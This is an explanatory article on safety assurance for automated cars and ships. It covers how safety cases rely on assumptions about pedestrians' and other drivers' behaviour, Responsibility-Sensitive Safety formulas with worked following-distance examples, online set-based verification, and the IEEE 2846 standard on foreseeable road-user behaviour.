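# Safety assurance for autonomous vehicles and ships that interact with people and other agents

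## Why other people's behaviour enters the safety argument

Safety assurance means giving good reasons to believe that a system will never, or only very rarely, cause serious harm. Makers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have practised it for decades, and makers of automated cars and ships are now expected to do the same. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather and traffic engineers designed it for. An automated ship has a comparable domain of waters, weather and shipping.

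Autonomous vehicles and ships operate among pedestrians, cyclists, drivers and ships' crews, and increasingly among other autonomous machines. Whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on what the pedestrian does as well as on the car's brakes, so an argument that the car is safe has to include claims about the pedestrian's behaviour. Engineers can't establish the limits of that behaviour by testing, as they can with a brake.

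### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes its parts. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments that justify some of the claims. The argument connects claims and evidence in steps, each establishing a parent claim from subclaims or from evidence, up to a single top claim. In the example from *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), the top claim is that a fleet of driverless transport robots is acceptably safe for its intended use.

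The claims hold only under certain assumptions about the environment, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard finding and stating these assumptions as often the most difficult and fault-prone part of systems engineering. Aviation supports this view. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not deal with every hazard, and in some cases to a faulty description of the environment behind those requirements. Trained pilots fly those aircraft, but an autonomous car has to cope with people who have had no training in dealing with it.

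Road testing alone cannot establish that a self-driving car is safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate of fatal accidents at a little over 10 per billion miles and consider one death per billion miles as a target for self-driving cars, though they think the public may demand far better. If a system runs for *n* hours without failure, and the testers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failure is about even. A company would therefore have to drive a billion miles without a death, which takes some 33 million hours at 30 miles per hour, to have about an even chance of driving the next billion without one. By their account, if the testers also gain confidence from studying the design, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more, but that prediction still assumes that the future will resemble the past.

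### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a car approaches a crossing without signals at 50 km/h, and one pedestrian stands at the kerb. The claim is that the car will not hit them. Let the system take half a second to react and then brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is speed times reaction time, plus speed squared over twice the braking rate, which comes to about 7 + 16 = 23 metres. If the pedestrian steps out with the car 40 metres away, it can stop with room to spare. At 15 metres it will still be doing about 35 km/h when it reaches the crossing, however good the software. The claim therefore needs several things to be true of the pedestrian:

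- They do not step into the car's path once the car is inside its stopping distance.
- They move no faster than some assumed speed, so that a person running up from behind the kerb does not reach the lane before the car can respond.
- They do not stop, stumble or turn back in the lane when the car's plan relies on their having cleared it.
- They do not emerge from behind a parked van too late for the sensors to be of use.
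- If the car slows to let them cross, they do not hesitate and then set off just as it pulls away.

Each of these is a behavioural assumption, meaning that it states what other people or machines will do and a safety claim depends on it. Adding these assumptions to the original claim gives an assume-guarantee claim: if the pedestrian keeps within these limits, the car will not hit them. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules from the company Mobileye, expresses such limits as formulas.

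The "if" splits the work in two. Write *H* for a collision and *A* for the event that the assumptions hold. Then

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *A*) · P(*A*) + P(*H* | not *A*) · P(not *A*).

Design, testing and proof can shrink the first term, perhaps to zero. The second term depends on how often people break the assumptions and how well the car responds when they do. If one pedestrian in 100,000 breaks them, and one breach in ten ends in a collision, then a car with a flawless proof still hits someone once in a million encounters on average, and the proof does not help to estimate that rate.

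The choice of assumption is thus itself a safety decision. If a designer assumes that no pedestrian ever steps out early, the guarantee is easy to prove but of little use on a street, while a car designed to allow for everything physically possible can barely move. Reasonably foreseeable behaviour, the range of things others may do that a designer has to allow for, lies between these extremes, and much of the argument about automated driving is about where that range ends.

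Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that the safety case for such a car can be deductive, because the car operates in an open world that nobody can fully predict. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that it can, provided the case marks the parts that remain incompletely characterised and the company either monitors them in operation or accepts them as residual risk. This works fairly well for pedestrians. The assumption that nobody steps out inside the stopping distance is not true of everyone, but a company can write it down, estimate how often it fails and count the breaches in service. The approach does not help with assumptions that nobody thought to write down.

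### What an encounter asks of each party

*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) describes a space-sharing conflict as a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. An interaction occurs when that prospect influences the behaviour of both. If a pedestrian waits while a driver passes without slowing or looking, only the pedestrian has adapted, so on this definition they have not interacted.

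Whether a situation meets the definition depends on who is observing it. A driver who sees a pedestrian walking towards the road while looking at a phone may see an obvious conflict, while the pedestrian, who has not noticed the car, sees none. Markkula and colleagues consider this a strength of the definition, because road users act on the information they have. In a safety case, a record of positions and speeds may therefore not show whether the pedestrian was waiting for the car or had not seen it.

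Social cognition is the set of processes an agent uses to perceive, predict and respond to others' intentions and actions. *Social cognition*, a review of the subject, treats it as ordinary information processing (perception, attention, memory and action planning) in a social setting. *You ≠ me*, on how people differ in these abilities, stresses that even in a simple face-to-face exchange, each person must infer the other's state of mind while adjusting their own behaviour.

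Theory of mind is the narrower ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and use them to predict what that agent will do. *Measurement of Cognition for the National Children's Study* describes the classic test, in which a boy called Max puts chocolate in a drawer and goes away, and someone moves it to the cupboard. A child who expects Max to look in the drawer has understood that people act on their beliefs, even false ones. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (Frith and Singer, 2008) distinguishes this ability from reading other people's movements and the intentions behind them, and from empathy, which means sharing their feelings.

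Shared intentionality goes further, because two or more agents form a joint goal and coordinate their plans to reach it. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that only humans can do this. Computers can exchange messages and follow a program for acting together, but in their view that is different from persuading others of an idea and forming a team around it.

An autonomous car at a crossing can predict much of what pedestrians will do from their movement. Someone leaning forward with a foot off the kerb, for example, is probably about to walk. When the same posture could go with different beliefs, the car needs something like theory of mind, or a statistical substitute for it, though it does not seem to need empathy. A pedestrian may wrongly expect the car to stop because the last one did, and could be hit as a result.

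Whether the car needs shared intentionality is less clear. *Negotiating the Traffic* (Chater, Misyak and colleagues, 2018) describes driving as joint action, in which people negotiate over shared road space. In a seminar on coordination in general, Chater and colleagues argued that prediction may not be enough, because if each party predicts the other and picks the best response, the reasoning can become circular. They propose that people instead work out what both would agree to if they could bargain and, where the answer is obvious, do their part. That would be a minimal, brief joint plan. The proposal is theoretical, however, and a car can often manage without a joint plan by slowing early and waiting, though this takes longer.

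Ships' crews get part of their joint plan from the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). When two vessels cross, the rules designate one as the give-way vessel, which must keep clear, and the other as the stand-on vessel, which must at first hold its course and speed. The stand-on crew still has to judge whether the other crew has seen them and agrees about who gives way. Two crews that agree on a manoeuvre by radio come closer to a joint plan than most road users do.

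### Why the car cannot guarantee safety alone

Without assumptions about pedestrians' behaviour, a car could guarantee safety close to them only by moving very slowly or stopping. If a pedestrian at the crossing stands one metre from the car's path and may step out at any moment at a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, they can reach the path in about 0.67 seconds, of which the system spends half a second reacting. To be sure of stopping by then, the car must pass at no more than about 1 m/s, which is slower than the pedestrian walks. If the pedestrian may run at 3 m/s, they can reach the path before the brakes come on, so no speed above zero guarantees that the car will stop in time.

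Even a stationary car can be struck from behind, and braking hard for a pedestrian shifts some of the risk to whoever is following. Bloomfield and Rushby recall an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged them for several yards. Cruise could not control the first impact but could control the dragging. It lost its licence to operate in the city, though its poor initial response to the incident probably contributed. The system still has duties after somebody else breaches theirs, so the safety case also needs claims about what the system does after an assumption has failed.

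### Why the evidence shifts when the machine arrives

People watch how a car moves and act on what they see. Markkula and colleagues point out that one behaviour can serve several functions, as when slowing down both changes where a car will be and signals that it will yield. A change to the braking software therefore changes what pedestrians see and how they respond.

People can change their behaviour in response to an automated driving system (ADS), which weakens any estimate of how often they break the safety case's assumptions. Film of a crossing used by human drivers shows how pedestrians behave towards human drivers. The safety case needs the rate for pedestrians facing this ADS, perhaps after residents have spent a year learning that it always gives way. Researchers on prediction call such a change a policy-induced shift. Bloomfield and Rushby include the ways people adapt to a system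 and find unforeseen uses for it among the hazards that a narrow analysis misses. Their method of building confidence year by year, in which each safe year supports the next, also requires an argument that the environment has not changed.

Experiments with the real system would be the natural way to address this, but few have been suitable. According to *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), most studies either put people in driving simulators with pre-programmed vehicles that cannot interact, or observe individual cases on real roads without detailed data on movement and perception. Researchers can use a pre-programmed car to learn how someone reacts to a given deceleration, but not what happens when the car reacts in turn.

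### Harm between parts that work, and where the system ends

In one possible case, the car stops at the crossing and the pedestrian, unsure what it will do, does not cross. After two seconds the software classes the pedestrian as waiting and releases the brake. At the same moment, the pedestrian decides that the stopped car must be yielding and steps out. The cameras, planner and brakes have all met their specifications, and the pedestrian has done nothing reckless.

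In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) call this type of event a systemic failure, meaning one that arises from interactions among a system's components or between the system and its environment. They argue that the main car safety standards do not fully cover it. ISO 26262 deals with component faults. ISO 21448 adds hazards from functions that are inadequate even without a fault, but some conditions that expose these inadequacies will stay unknown until the car meets them in traffic. Burton and McDermid also describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from a system and what its specification can state. For example, people may want a car to give way to anyone who wants to cross, but a specification has to express this in terms of position, posture and speed, and will then misclassify somebody waiting for a bus.

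Whether such a collision counts as the system's failure depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the boundary encloses only the car, nothing inside it has gone wrong, and the hazard appears only when the boundary also includes the pedestrian and the crossing. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on the wider boundary because the hazards lie in the environment and a mechanism can be called safe only in combination with its surroundings. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. In their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, complaining that attention has drifted from the safe use of AI to "safe AI".

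A wider boundary makes the safety case harder to build because it includes things that no engineer controls. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* recommends a modular method, in which a manufacturer can assemble much of its case from cases its suppliers provide, but no supplier provides a case for pedestrians. The practical minimum is to state explicitly what the case covers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), written for advanced AI in general, asks for a description of what lies inside the assured boundary, what counts as environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim is in force. The last item matters for a car whose maker can change its behaviour towards other road users overnight with a software update.

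The boundary is harder to place when more machines are involved. In *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, Faulkner and Nicholson (2023) ask how anyone can assure a system in which several software agents interact, and they raise the problem of common-cause failures. For example, cars running the same software may all misjudge a pedestrian in the same way, whereas human drivers make different mistakes.

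### Social cognition as a research problem for assurance

Specialists in assurance have begun to identify this gap but have so far done little more. McDermid's 2020 slides, *Assuring Autonomy*, list among the reasons assurance is hard the question of how autonomous and human-operated systems "understand" each other, including each other's intentions. The slides also list what arguments and evidence about humans need to address. Most of the items concern the person in the driving seat, such as how long a driver takes to regain awareness after inattention. The last item is social cognition and its disruption by autonomy, but the slides offer no method for addressing it.

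In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby list four urgent research topics: hazard analysis suited to AI, layered architectures that check behaviour while the system runs, assurance for machine perception, and the mechanisms behind emergent behaviour, language, intelligence and shared intentionality. They include the fourth because they do not expect anyone to assure general-purpose AI without a better understanding of cognition and teamwork. For self-driving cars, they favour a more conventional approach that uses simple, well-understood guards such as emergency braking, with diverse perception systems in front of them.

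Applying the fourth topic to traffic is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one. A guard that brakes at the last second still relies on the pedestrian not stepping out any later. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of both the system and its environment, so that engineers can judge more rigorously whether their safety requirements are complete. A model of a crossing would have to include why people step out.

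Several kinds of evidence bear on the pedestrian at the kerb, and each answers a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Proof | Can the car still hit a pedestrian who keeps within the assumed limits? |
| Measurement of traffic | How often do people exceed those limits, and by how much? |
| Cognitive theory | Why does a person step out or wait, and what would change that? |
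| Machine prediction | How well can software forecast this pedestrian's next few seconds? |
| Experiments and field studies | What do people do when the approaching car drives itself? |
| Simulation | How does the system fare in encounters too rare or dangerous to stage, and would a competent human driver do better? |
| Service record | How often does harm occur in actual use? |
| Accident investigation | Which assumption failed in a particular crash, and why? |

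## Proofs that hold if others behave as assumed

A proof that a car will not collide must assume some limit on what other road users do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a busy motorway with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If those vehicles close in, the car cannot avoid a collision.

These proofs have to assume that others will behave better than the worst case. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that a calculation that treats every driver in dense traffic as trying to hit the car will find a collision every few seconds. Engineers have developed two main ways to limit what others are assumed to do. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) sets numerical limits on how sharply others brake, accelerate and swerve, while set-based verification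 computes every position that others could reach without breaking traffic law.

### The five rules

RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn the assumptions that a careful driver makes about others into formulas, starting from five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
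- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Wait for others to give you right of way, and do not take it.
- Take care where you cannot see far.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

They wanted rules that match how people read the law, that let a car drive assertively enough to be useful, and that an engineer can check rigorously. For instance, a car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would be careful, but in most places it would block traffic.

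They argue for proof over test mileage partly because changing a single line of the planning software would restart the count of test miles. A proof about the rules remains valid after such a change, provided the new software still follows those rules.

### Deriving the following distance

Suppose an automated car follows another car in a single lane. The leader may brake hard without warning, and the follower needs enough room to stop behind it. Write *v*₁ for the follower's speed and *v*₂ for the leader's, and let

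- *t* be the follower's response time;
- *a* be the hardest the follower might accelerate during that time;
- *b* be the weakest braking it will then apply;
- *B* be the hardest braking the leader will apply, with *B* greater than *b*.

During the response time the follower covers *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² and reaches a speed of *v*₁ + *at*. It then needs a further (*v*₁ + *at*)²/(2*b*) to stop. The leader stops within *v*₂²/(2*B*). The gap has to make up the difference, so the minimum safe distance is

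*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative.

Comparing stopping points is enough because the leader brakes harder than the follower. The gap grows while the leader is faster. Once their speeds match, the leader becomes slower and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.4 metres while responding and 57.8 metres while braking, 68.2 metres in all. The leader stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be about 43 metres. If the designer assumes that the leader never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the leader stops in 33.3 metres and a gap of about 35 metres is enough.

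If the follower keeps the shorter gap and the leader then brakes at 8 m/s² after all, the follower has 59.8 metres to stop but needs 68.2. In the worst case, it hits the stationary leader at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

In this worst case, the follower accelerates for half a second and then brakes at only 4 m/s². If it holds its speed while responding, it stops almost exactly at the leader's bumper. If it accelerates but then brakes at 4.7 m/s², it also stops in time. The guarantee therefore no longer holds when an assumption is broken, but a crash does not always follow.

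### From one emergency stop to a whole journey

To cover a whole drive, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call any gap shorter than *d* a dangerous situation and define a proper response to it. During the response time, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The leader must not brake harder than *B*.

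Safety then follows by induction. Before the follower first sets off, it has hit nobody and the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, no collision occurs, because two cars have to pass through an unsafe gap before they touch. If the gap becomes unsafe, the follower makes the proper response, and the distance formula guarantees that it either regains a safe gap or stops short of the leader. When it next sets off, the gap is safe, and the same reasoning applies.

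There is a separate minimum sideways distance, which leaves room for both cars to drift towards each other during the response time and then straighten up. Two cars can only collide if they are too close in both directions, so the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars travelling side by side are already too close lengthways, so if one drifts towards the other, it has to stop drifting. A car that gets too close to the one ahead in its lane has to brake.

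When several cars are nearby, the automated car works out its response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit. If every car on a road does this, none of them collide, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call utopia. At junctions, the car on the priority route may drive normally as long as the other car can still stop before entering. A route with a green light has priority over one with a red light, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

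The rules for pedestrians assume that they watch for cars and stop for them, which somebody looking at a phone may not do. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian stands on a residential street, where pedestrians have priority. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², she needs 50 centimetres to start moving, notice the danger and stop. The car must therefore be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around her. By this calculation, it may pass a metre away from her at 50 km/h. Without the assumption that she will watch and stop, she might step out at any moment, and the safe speed would be only about 1 m/s.

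### Computing every legal movement

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich assumes that other road users obey traffic law. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines legal safety as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within traffic rules. The car checks each plan as it drives, so engineers do not have to list every scenario in advance.

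To find another vehicle's legal movements, software first computes all the space the vehicle could physically reach, then removes the parts it could enter only by breaking a rule. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) demonstrates this on a road with a no-passing sign. Its method gives a region that still contains every legal movement but is smaller than the one left by simply cutting away the forbidden areas, so the automated car has more room to plan.

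Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe how a car uses these regions:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a path, based on what others will most likely do.
2. A safety layer computes the region that each of the others could legally occupy at each future moment.
3. The layer finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car can still avoid all these regions.
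4. From that point it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre, which ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. The car follows the proposed path only if the layer has verified both the path up to that point and the manoeuvre after it.

If the layer cannot verify the next proposal in time, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre already verified. The argument is again by induction, since the car starts with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre and replaces it only once another has been verified.

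Gentler fail-safe braking reduces how much traffic the layer can tolerate, because the car must avoid a larger region and the layer rejects more plans. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses fail-safe braking of 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and excessive caution. From 50 km/h, a car braking at that rate takes about 3.5 seconds to stop, during which a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers more than 5 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² halves both the time and the distance the pedestrian covers.

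In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) reports over a hundred tests of the group's method on a real BMW 7-series, using a static obstacle, simulated vehicles and simulated pedestrians, and further simulations with data from real traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even when the planner ignored all other road users or relied on machine learning. In tests with recorded traffic the safety layer did not make the car overly cautious, and user studies with an adaptive cruise control system suggested that passengers felt safer and more comfortable with it. Althoff told Tech Briefs that in simulations built from drives through Munich, the layer prevented accidents without any loss of driving performance.

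These tests are good evidence that the layer works in real time and can contain a bad planner. They are weaker evidence about encounters with people, because the simulated pedestrians behaved as programmed and people in a recording cannot react to a car that was not there.

Because the layer does not rely on the planner being correct, researchers have since put it around much less predictable software. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to choose manoeuvres, then checks them with reachable sets. It checks plans against the most likely movements of other vehicles to rule out breaches of traffic rules, and against all their possible movements to rule out collisions. The guarantee covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules and vehicle models.

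Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on others following common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own method has the same weakness if others break the law, though they add that its predictions can adjust to individual misbehaviour. The two methods' assumptions differ in places. For example, braking at 8 m/s² for a child in the road is legal, so a set of legal behaviours should include it, but an RSS limit of 6 m/s² leaves it out. Engineers using either method still have to choose a maximum braking rate.

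### What logicians found in the rules

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, separates what an RSS proof assumes from what it guarantees. He treats each rule as a pair. One part is a condition that the car can check from current positions and speeds, such as the minimum gap, and the other is a proper response. Two requirements then apply:

- Safety: if the condition holds when the car begins the proper response, no collision follows.
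- Responsibility: while the car carries out the response, it keeps to the five principles.

The proof of safety assumes that other drivers follow the principles, and the proof of responsibility lets those drivers assume the same of the automated car. Hasuo acknowledges that only the safety proof is strictly mathematical, because the principles are informal.

He also shows that the formula can give an unsafe gap if the condition that the leader brakes harder than the follower is not met. Suppose the values are reversed, so that the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader, perhaps a heavy lorry, at no more than 4. At 20 m/s, with the other values unchanged, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the follower would stop well before the lorry does. In the first second or so, however, the follower closes in by about 2.4 metres, so with a smaller gap it would hit the lorry while both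 were still moving.

To prove an entire car safe, engineers would have to show that at every moment either some rule's condition holds or the car is carrying out a response that it began while the condition held. Hasuo sees this as difficult because the driving software is too complex to verify and each rule covers only one type of scenario, such as following or cutting in. His workaround resembles the simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby favour. A complex controller normally drives the car, and a small decision module hands over to a simple controller when a rule's condition is about to fail. Engineers then need to verify only the decision module and the simple controller. In a scenario that no rule covers, though, the car still relies on the unverified complex controller.

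Later work makes rules easier to prove and combine. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a program logic for statements of the form "if this condition holds at the start, the manoeuvre ends in that condition, with no collision along the way". The end condition can include a goal, such as stopping at a chosen point on the hard shoulder. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the logic to junctions, where a car must plan several steps. If one manoeuvre ends in the condition that the next requires, their proofs combine into one for the whole sequence.

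Hasuo warns that people make mistakes in handwritten proofs and wants software to check them. The original paper seems to contain a similar mistake in an example. It states that a pedestrian running at 10 km/h might cover roughly 15 metres before stopping, but its formula gives about 5 metres for the values it specifies.

Proofs need maintenance because engineers keep changing the systems the proofs describe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) addresses this problem for ACAS X, a US system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. Its safety proofs depend partly on human behaviour, because they make assumptions about the pilot's reaction time. The original proof used a formula that was easy to reason about but too slow to run on an aircraft. Carrying the result over to a faster formula took more than 200 tactics (commands to proof-checking software), and the paper's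 method reduced this to 16.

In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to examine what the rules oblige a car to do. In the version they use, an agent ought to bring something about if all of its best available actions would guarantee it. They leave out the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents, which they consider too vague to formalise, and find problems in the remaining rules.

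No engineer can design a controller to meet a plain duty never to hit anyone from behind, because that duty stays in force even when a collision has become unavoidable. The revised rule is a duty not to bring about such a collision when the car has an alternative. The right-of-way rule has two problems. As written, it forbids taking priority but does not require anybody to receive it, so everyone could wait for ever. Its first formal version also absurdly gives a car that slides unavoidably into a junction on a wet road a duty to make everyone else give way. The revised version therefore makes granting priority to someone a duty of the group as a whole.

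Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious criticism is that RSS considers other cars one at a time. If a car brakes repeatedly, the driver behind may do the same, until a third car runs into the second. RSS makes the first car responsible only for its own collisions, and they conclude that this in effect permits it to facilitate accidents between others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit responsibility in this way for a practical reason. If a car also had to speed up for a driver approaching fast from behind, this could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead, and it would have to analyse all the traffic at once. Another defence is that the third driver should have kept a safe distance. That works if everyone follows the rules, but the accident in the example happens because someone did not.

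### Freedom from blame and avoidance of harm

A car can satisfy every rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and still kill someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches the crossing on green. They hold that the car may assume the pedestrian will stay on the pavement and may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and is hit, the car is not responsible under RSS.

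Dividing responsibility this way has some appeal for manufacturers. Hasuo argues that uncertainty about the limits of their liability holds back deployment, and that RSS would help to settle it. Pek and Althoff likewise see an advantage in being able to show after a collision that someone else broke the traffic rules. A court may need to know this, but a safety case is an argument that harm will be rare, whoever is at fault.

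The fifth rule adds protection when another road user has failed to respond properly. It requires the automated car to look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking harder or steering away. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision if the other party continues as they are, without breaking the car's duties to anyone else nearby. However, there is no theorem guaranteeing that such a manoeuvre will exist. The assumption that the other party will continue as they are is also crude, since a pedestrian who sees a car coming at them may well stop or jump back.

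Proof can still form part of an argument about harm if someone estimates the risk the proof doesn't cover. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) recommends proving safety across a chosen set of scenarios and quantifying the risk outside it. Engineers want the set to be large, but a larger set is harder to verify, and simplifying it to make the proof feasible may exclude unusual cases.

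### Parameters, perception and traffic flow

The formula treats braking rates as fixed, but they depend on the road surface, the tyres, the load and the slope. A car cannot determine how good the brakes of the car in front are, and may not be able to determine the state of its own tyres. Small changes in the braking rates alter the minimum gap considerably, as the calculations below show for two cars at 20 m/s. The last column assumes that each car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

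| Assumptions | Minimum gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example (0.5 s; 3, 4 and 8 m/s²) | 43 m | 1,500 |
| Leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 35 m | 1,810 |
| Example values quoted by Hasuo (0.3 s; 2, 4 and 8 m/s²) | 34 m | 1,840 |
| Worked example on a 5% downhill slope, which weakens both cars' braking | 50 m | 1,320 |
| Follower on poor tyres, braking at only 3 m/s² | 62 m | 1,070 |
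| Leader could stop instantly | 68 m | 980 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the values are a choice between soundness and usefulness. They want regulators to set them, with different values for wet roads, ice and snow. That would make the assumptions public and consistent, but the car would still have to recognise a patch of ice before reaching it. The values also need support from measurements of how people drive. The IEEE 2846 standard on assumptions about other road users addresses this need.

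The theorem takes positions and speeds as given, so it does not cover errors in perception. If the car in the worked example overestimates the gap by 3 metres, the worst case becomes a collision at about 18 km/h. Engineers can add a margin to cover measurement errors like this, but no margin helps if the car fails to detect a pedestrian. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view.

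Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem that needs its own evidence. They propose independent sensing systems, at least two of which can detect any given object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough for validation. This estimate depends on the systems failing independently, but fog or low sun might cause several to fail at once. Hasuo cites further work on rules that tolerate errors in measured positions and on neural networks that output confidence estimates.

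Cautious values also reduce the number of cars that fit on a road. In the table, when a follower assumes the leader can stop instantly, about a third fewer cars fit than in the worked example. Human drivers may also cut into such long gaps, forcing the follower to drop back again. In a crowd, a planner that avoids every position others might reach can fail to move at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

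One remedy is to let the proper response include swerving as well as braking. Hasuo notes that the car can then safely accept a shorter gap, at least when there is space beside it. He also suggests rules that take account of what others intend and know. Drivers have different duties depending on whether the automated car is signalling a turn, so it would help if the car could make sure that they had noticed the signal. The proof would then need an assumption about what another driver has seen and understood, which is much harder to check than a braking rate.

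## Measuring what other road users can be expected to do

RSS and set-based verification both need figures for other people's behaviour, such as how hard the car in front may brake and how fast a pedestrian may run. Engineers can take these figures from a regulation, measure them in traffic, or work them out from what the law entitles a driver to expect. The resulting values for the front car's braking range from about 2 to 10 m/s².

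### A standard that names the quantities

The main standard on such assumptions is IEEE 2846-2022. IEEE (2022), an international engineering association, presented the final draft in slides in January 2022 and published the standard that April. It concerns "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the slides define as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The draft covers seven situations in which an automated car may find itself:

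- driving behind another road user;
- driving beside one whose path does not cross its own;
- driving with one road user ahead and another behind;
- meeting a pedestrian or cyclist who is crossing, perhaps against a red signal;
- meeting oncoming traffic whose path may briefly overlap with its own, as when overtaking;
- negotiating a junction with everyone in view;
- negotiating a junction where a bus, tree or bend hides somebody.

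It sorts other road users into pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users, and vehicles, whether human-driven or automated. For each situation and class, it identifies which aspects of the other road user's movement could bring it closer to the automated car. When the automated car is behind another vehicle, only that vehicle's hardest braking matters. When the two are side by side, the relevant quantities include the other vehicle's sideways speed and acceleration, its heading, how far it wanders within its lane, and its response time. When the other vehicle is following, they are its hardest acceleration, weakest braking and longest response time.

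Each assumption is a bound on β(*t*), the other vehicle's braking at time *t*. The assumption is β(*t*) ≤ β_max for a vehicle in front, where the danger is sudden braking, and β(*t*) ≥ β_min for a vehicle behind, where the danger is braking too gently.

Developers have to choose values for β_max and β_min themselves. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard sets only a minimum, which regulators or manufacturers are expected to refine. The standard also leaves open how the operational design domain should affect the assumptions. IEEE's working group puts errors in perception and prediction outside the standard's scope and warns that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

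The slides nevertheless claim that IEEE 2846 is the only automated driving standard that offers a framework for acceptable risk. That is hard to accept while the standard doesn't specify values. One company could assume that leading cars brake at up to 4 m/s² and another could assume 10 m/s², and both would have considered the quantity the standard requires.

According to the slides, regulators had set only two relevant figures by early 2022. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking by the system itself above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, which gives little direct information about other drivers. A German regulation lets developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², close to the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. In the RSS example with two cars at 72 km/h, raising the front car's assumed maximum braking from 8 to 10 m/s² lengthens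 the minimum gap from 43 to 48 metres.

### Guidance on choosing the values

In April 2025, IEEE published a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to choose values for these assumptions (IEEE, 2025). It covers identifying which assumptions apply in a given context and what values are reasonable, updating them as the situation develops, and validating the choice. For the pedestrian at the kerb, a developer might first assume a top walking speed suited to the street, raise it if the person starts running, and check how the car behaves with these values.

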